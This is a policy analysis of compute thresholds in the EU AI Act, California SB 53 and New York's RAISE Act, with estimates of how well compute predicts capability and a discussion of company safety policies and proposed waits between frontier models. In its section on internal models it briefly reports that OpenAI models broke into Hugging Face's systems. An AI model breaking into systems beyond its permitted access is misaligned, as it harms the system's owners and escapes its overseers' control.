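The duties also continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the developer, so after a false alarm the developer has to comply for some months but not indefinitely. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, which would presumably include test results far above the forecast. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

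Mistakes are harder to correct when the threshold misses a model that poses systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which start with more metadata: parameters, training data, compute and the types of input and output. The European Commission acknowledges that smaller models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding. But the developer of such a model has not notified the Commission, which must find out about it some other way. Once the Commission designates a model on these criteria, its developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

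The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect in July left the duties for general-purpose models in place (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*).

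Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the compute threshold when necessary, but the number has not changed. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that prioritised reviewing the threshold that year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

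The guidelines also set a much lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. Evidence of a model's capabilities easily overrides this threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is exempt, while a smaller model that proves good at many tasks is covered.

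### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies only above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. Anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute is already a "frontier developer", but doesn't have to tell the state. The first document the law requires about a particular model is a public report, due when the developer releases the model to others.

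For most frontier developers, that report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, but little about capability. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. A start-up with little revenue could train an extremely capable model and be required to tell the public almost nothing about its dangers.

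California's law uses training compute to decide which models are frontier models, so test results can't change a model's status. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if tests find no dangerous capabilities. The law's requirements don't cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it shows every dangerous capability tested, and the law only encourages its developer to report serious incidents. Test results matter at the next stage, because each large developer of frontier models must have a framework that defines capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them.

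New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a revised version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the compute had cost more than $100 million. The final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and now has the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally gives them 15 days.

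| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| First duty for a new model | Notify within two weeks of learning that it will pass | Publish a report at release | Publish a report at release, from 2027 |
| Weak test results above the threshold | Commission may lift the extra duties | No effect | No effect |
| Strong test results below the threshold | Commission may designate the model | No effect | No effect |

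California's threshold may already exclude many leading models. If McCandlish's statement about their compute is right, the law does not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, though outsiders can't tell which ones. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the law would not require them for those models.

The state can correct this only slowly, because changing the number will take a new law. From January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

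The department also has to favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A definition based on compute is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, since Costa found no compute estimate for any of the closed 2026 models in the sample.

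All these rules work poorly for models that never leave the company. The EU guidelines treat a model's life as beginning at the start of pre-training, but the Act's definition of a provider refers to placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume internal models are exempt. The question became urgent after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company had used only internally. A rule that first applies at release would have come too late for that model, although California's quarterly summaries might have covered it.

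### How well compute sorts models

We can test these thresholds using the 41-fold efficiency gap that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If the spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a model at the 90th percentile is √41, or 6.4, times as efficient as a typical model from the same developer and period. It would match a typical 10^25 FLOP model with 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while a model at the 10th percentile would need 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

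The table extends this to other amounts of compute, assuming that efficiency is normally distributed on that scale.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? | Probability of matching a typical 10^25 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | No | 6% |
| 3 × 10^24 | No | 20% |
| 10^25 | At the threshold | 50% |
| 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 78% |
| 10^26 | Yes | 94% |

The threshold sorts models well when they are ten times above or below it, and badly when they are within a factor of three. The poor sorting near the threshold matters less because models differ so much in compute. In the same data, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Some of the 41-fold gap must also come from errors in outsiders' compute estimates, so a regulator with the developers' own figures should do somewhat better than the table. The 30% accuracy that the Commission expects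 is more than enough, because an error of that size changes a forecast near 50% by only about two points.

Other capabilities may be harder to sort by training compute. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on the hardest level of the MATH problems, the gap in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold. A very efficient model could match a typical 10^25 FLOP model with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. They suspect that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. A developer that concentrated on hacking could produce a similar spread in hacking ability.

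The table also shows how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify a given threshold. Suppose that a typical model at 10^25 FLOP is just capable enough to be dangerous. A threshold at 10^25 then requires action only when the probability of danger is at least 50%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. If a miss is about nine times as bad, action is justified at a probability of 10%, and the threshold should be 1.6 × 10^24. For a test that is easy enough to be worth requiring at a probability of 0.1%, the threshold should be about 10^23, close to where the EU's rules for general-purpose models begin. The last figure depends heavily on the assumption of normal tails, but less burdensome duties should have lower thresholds even without that assumption.

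#### Thresholds that age

The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time. Among major developers' models that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing, the lowest compute was at first 10^23.1 FLOP, for a model that scored 16.6%. By the end of the data it was 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction, for a model that scored 18.0%. With small developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

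If the compute needed to match the capabilities of a 10^25 FLOP model had also fallen 50-fold, 2 × 10^23 FLOP would now be enough. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the 50-fold fall comes from models trained with thousands of times less compute than the EU threshold, and 15% is a low score. It also follows only the model that needed the least compute, and that minimum tends to fall as developers release more models, even if methods don't improve. The average improvement shared by all developers was 7.5-fold over about 20 months. To keep up with that average, a threshold meant to catch models at a fixed level of danger would have to halve about every seven months.

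A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models has to rise, because the leading models use more compute every year. The EU's definition is relative, since the Commission says that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. By that standard 10^25 FLOP is becoming too low, which is why Bertuzzi calls it outdated. California defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by deaths, injuries and damage, but its threshold is intended to follow the most advanced models. As methods improve, models below 10^26 FLOP may become able to cause that much harm, and raising the threshold to keep up with the leading models would exempt more of them.

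### The argument over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute rises with capability, is easy to measure, and is available before training, when little other information is. An outside body can in principle check it, and a high threshold spares small companies and most researchers. But they wanted compute used only as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold should lead to closer scrutiny, such as notification and testing, but should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs.

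In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also from 2024, Sara Hooker argued against such rules, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger older ones, and developers can improve a model with little extra training compute by using better data, giving it tools or letting it do more computation when it answers. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

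Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. Compute was the best single predictor in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, but it accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores. Reasoning models support Hooker's warning, as the earlier comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 showed. The laws partly allow for this by counting reinforcement learning toward training compute, but they don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions.

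The remaining argument for compute thresholds is that they can be applied before training, when the developer has no test results. A regulator who rejects compute has to use some other metadata or wait. Hooker's index would help if its other components were also available early, but some, such as the number of users, are known only after release. Heim and Koessler's filter works well if exceeding the threshold leads to a test, because the test then corrects the forecast. It works less well in California, where a model can exceed the threshold during training and the public learns about it only at release. A filter also needs some check on the models it doesn't flag, such as the random tests described in the previous section.

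### Compute growth as a trigger in company policies

Companies first used compute to decide when to repeat their tests. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI called for evaluations whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubled. Anthropic set the interval at a fourfold increase in its September 2023 policy, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold increase in its May 2024 framework. All three companies have since revised these documents.

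Under the MMLU-Pro regression, those steps would raise a 50% score to 56%, 62% and 65%, respectively. The effect of a fourfold step is therefore about as large as the usual difference between two models with the same metadata, so a model could easily gain that much capability without triggering a test. Adjusting for better methods should prevent this, but only if the company can measure the improvement without running the tests.

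A trigger based on pre-training loss would have missed the ten-point gain from reinforcement learning between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's internal index. The early policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also required tests after a few months of further training. The two models came out eight months apart, so tests under that rule would have detected the gain. A trigger that uses both compute and time limits the damage from a bad forecast, because the next test is never more than a few months away. A false alarm leads to only one extra round of testing.

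### Safeguards before the tests are conclusive

Companies have also added safeguards when their tests left it unclear whether a model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection, which included tighter security for the model's weights and stronger measures to keep it from helping with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this level, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risks for ChatGPT agent that July. It later planned to treat every new model as possibly "High" in cybersecurity, which extends this approach to models it has not yet tested.

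Under such a policy, a company adds safeguards when a test result is ambiguous, and can skip them only if a test clearly rules out danger. Normally it adds them only after a test shows danger, so a missing or ambiguous result leads to no action. If the precaution proves unnecessary, some biologists will have had harmless questions refused and staff will have put up with stricter security, but the company can reverse both. The weakness is that the company, which pays for the safeguards, decides for itself when the doubt is serious enough to require them.

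#### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI development, which applies when the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

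The statement came five days after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration. That was an error in the dangerous direction, and the consequences of such an error get worse as progress speeds up. If the pace has doubled, a company that recognises the change three months late has already made as much progress in that time as it used to make in six months.

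A rule that waited for an observed speed-up might have taken much longer to apply. Suppose a company sets its threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues inferred a current figure of 1.7 from METR's report. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up is roughly an 80% range, and the 1.7 is just as uncertain, there is about a 31% chance that the true effect is already above 2. Acting on that chance would be right if a miss were more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, even though nobody had observed a doubling.

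Allowing expectation as a trigger therefore makes sense, but it makes the decision hard to check. A company could underestimate its model, as Anthropic apparently did in August, and outsiders would see only the conclusion. METR found the problem because it had access to internal data. A policy based on expectation needs an outside reviewer more than a policy based on test scores does, because there is no published score for others to try to reproduce. Stating the forecast as a number with a date would also help, since others could later check whether the company was right.

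### Proposals for a wait between models

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would provide for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver letting companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this had already become law in Europe in August 2025.

In November, Amodei published a fuller outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

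The wait would give evaluators time to work. METR's study inside Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would just fit into 90 days, while Anthropic's review before the wide internal use of Mythos Preview took only 24 hours. A false alarm would delay the use of one model for research by at most two or three months. If Anthropic's best score on the Epoch index kept rising at its average rate since September 2025, it would gain four to six points in 60 to 90 days. The actual loss from a delay would be smaller, because staff could keep using the previous model.

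The law's effect would depend largely on how it identified a "much stronger" model. Suppose the threshold were a gain of eight index points, and the company had to decide from the trend before running any tests. Epoch AI's trend line predicted that Claude Fable 5.2 would score 167.9, about five points above Claude Fable 5, so the company would not have had to wait. The model scored 174, a gain of more than eleven points, so the law would have missed a model it was meant to cover.

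Lawmakers could avoid this by making every new model from a leading company wait by default. The company could end the wait early by showing that the gain in capability was small, using tests that an outside evaluator had checked. An ordinary update would then be delayed by a few days. The forecast would still be useful for deciding how many evaluators to send and when. A bad forecast would cause delay or overwork instead of letting a dangerous model through.

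Lifland and colleagues call for a much stronger measure, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and put the chance of systems that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Even at 35%, weighing each possible mistake by its probability would favour a pause if failing to stop such systems were about twice as bad as pausing unnecessarily. But that calculation assumes that the systems' arrival would cause the harm and that a pause would prevent it. People who accept the forecast can still disagree about both assumptions, and a better forecast of capability would not resolve that disagreement.
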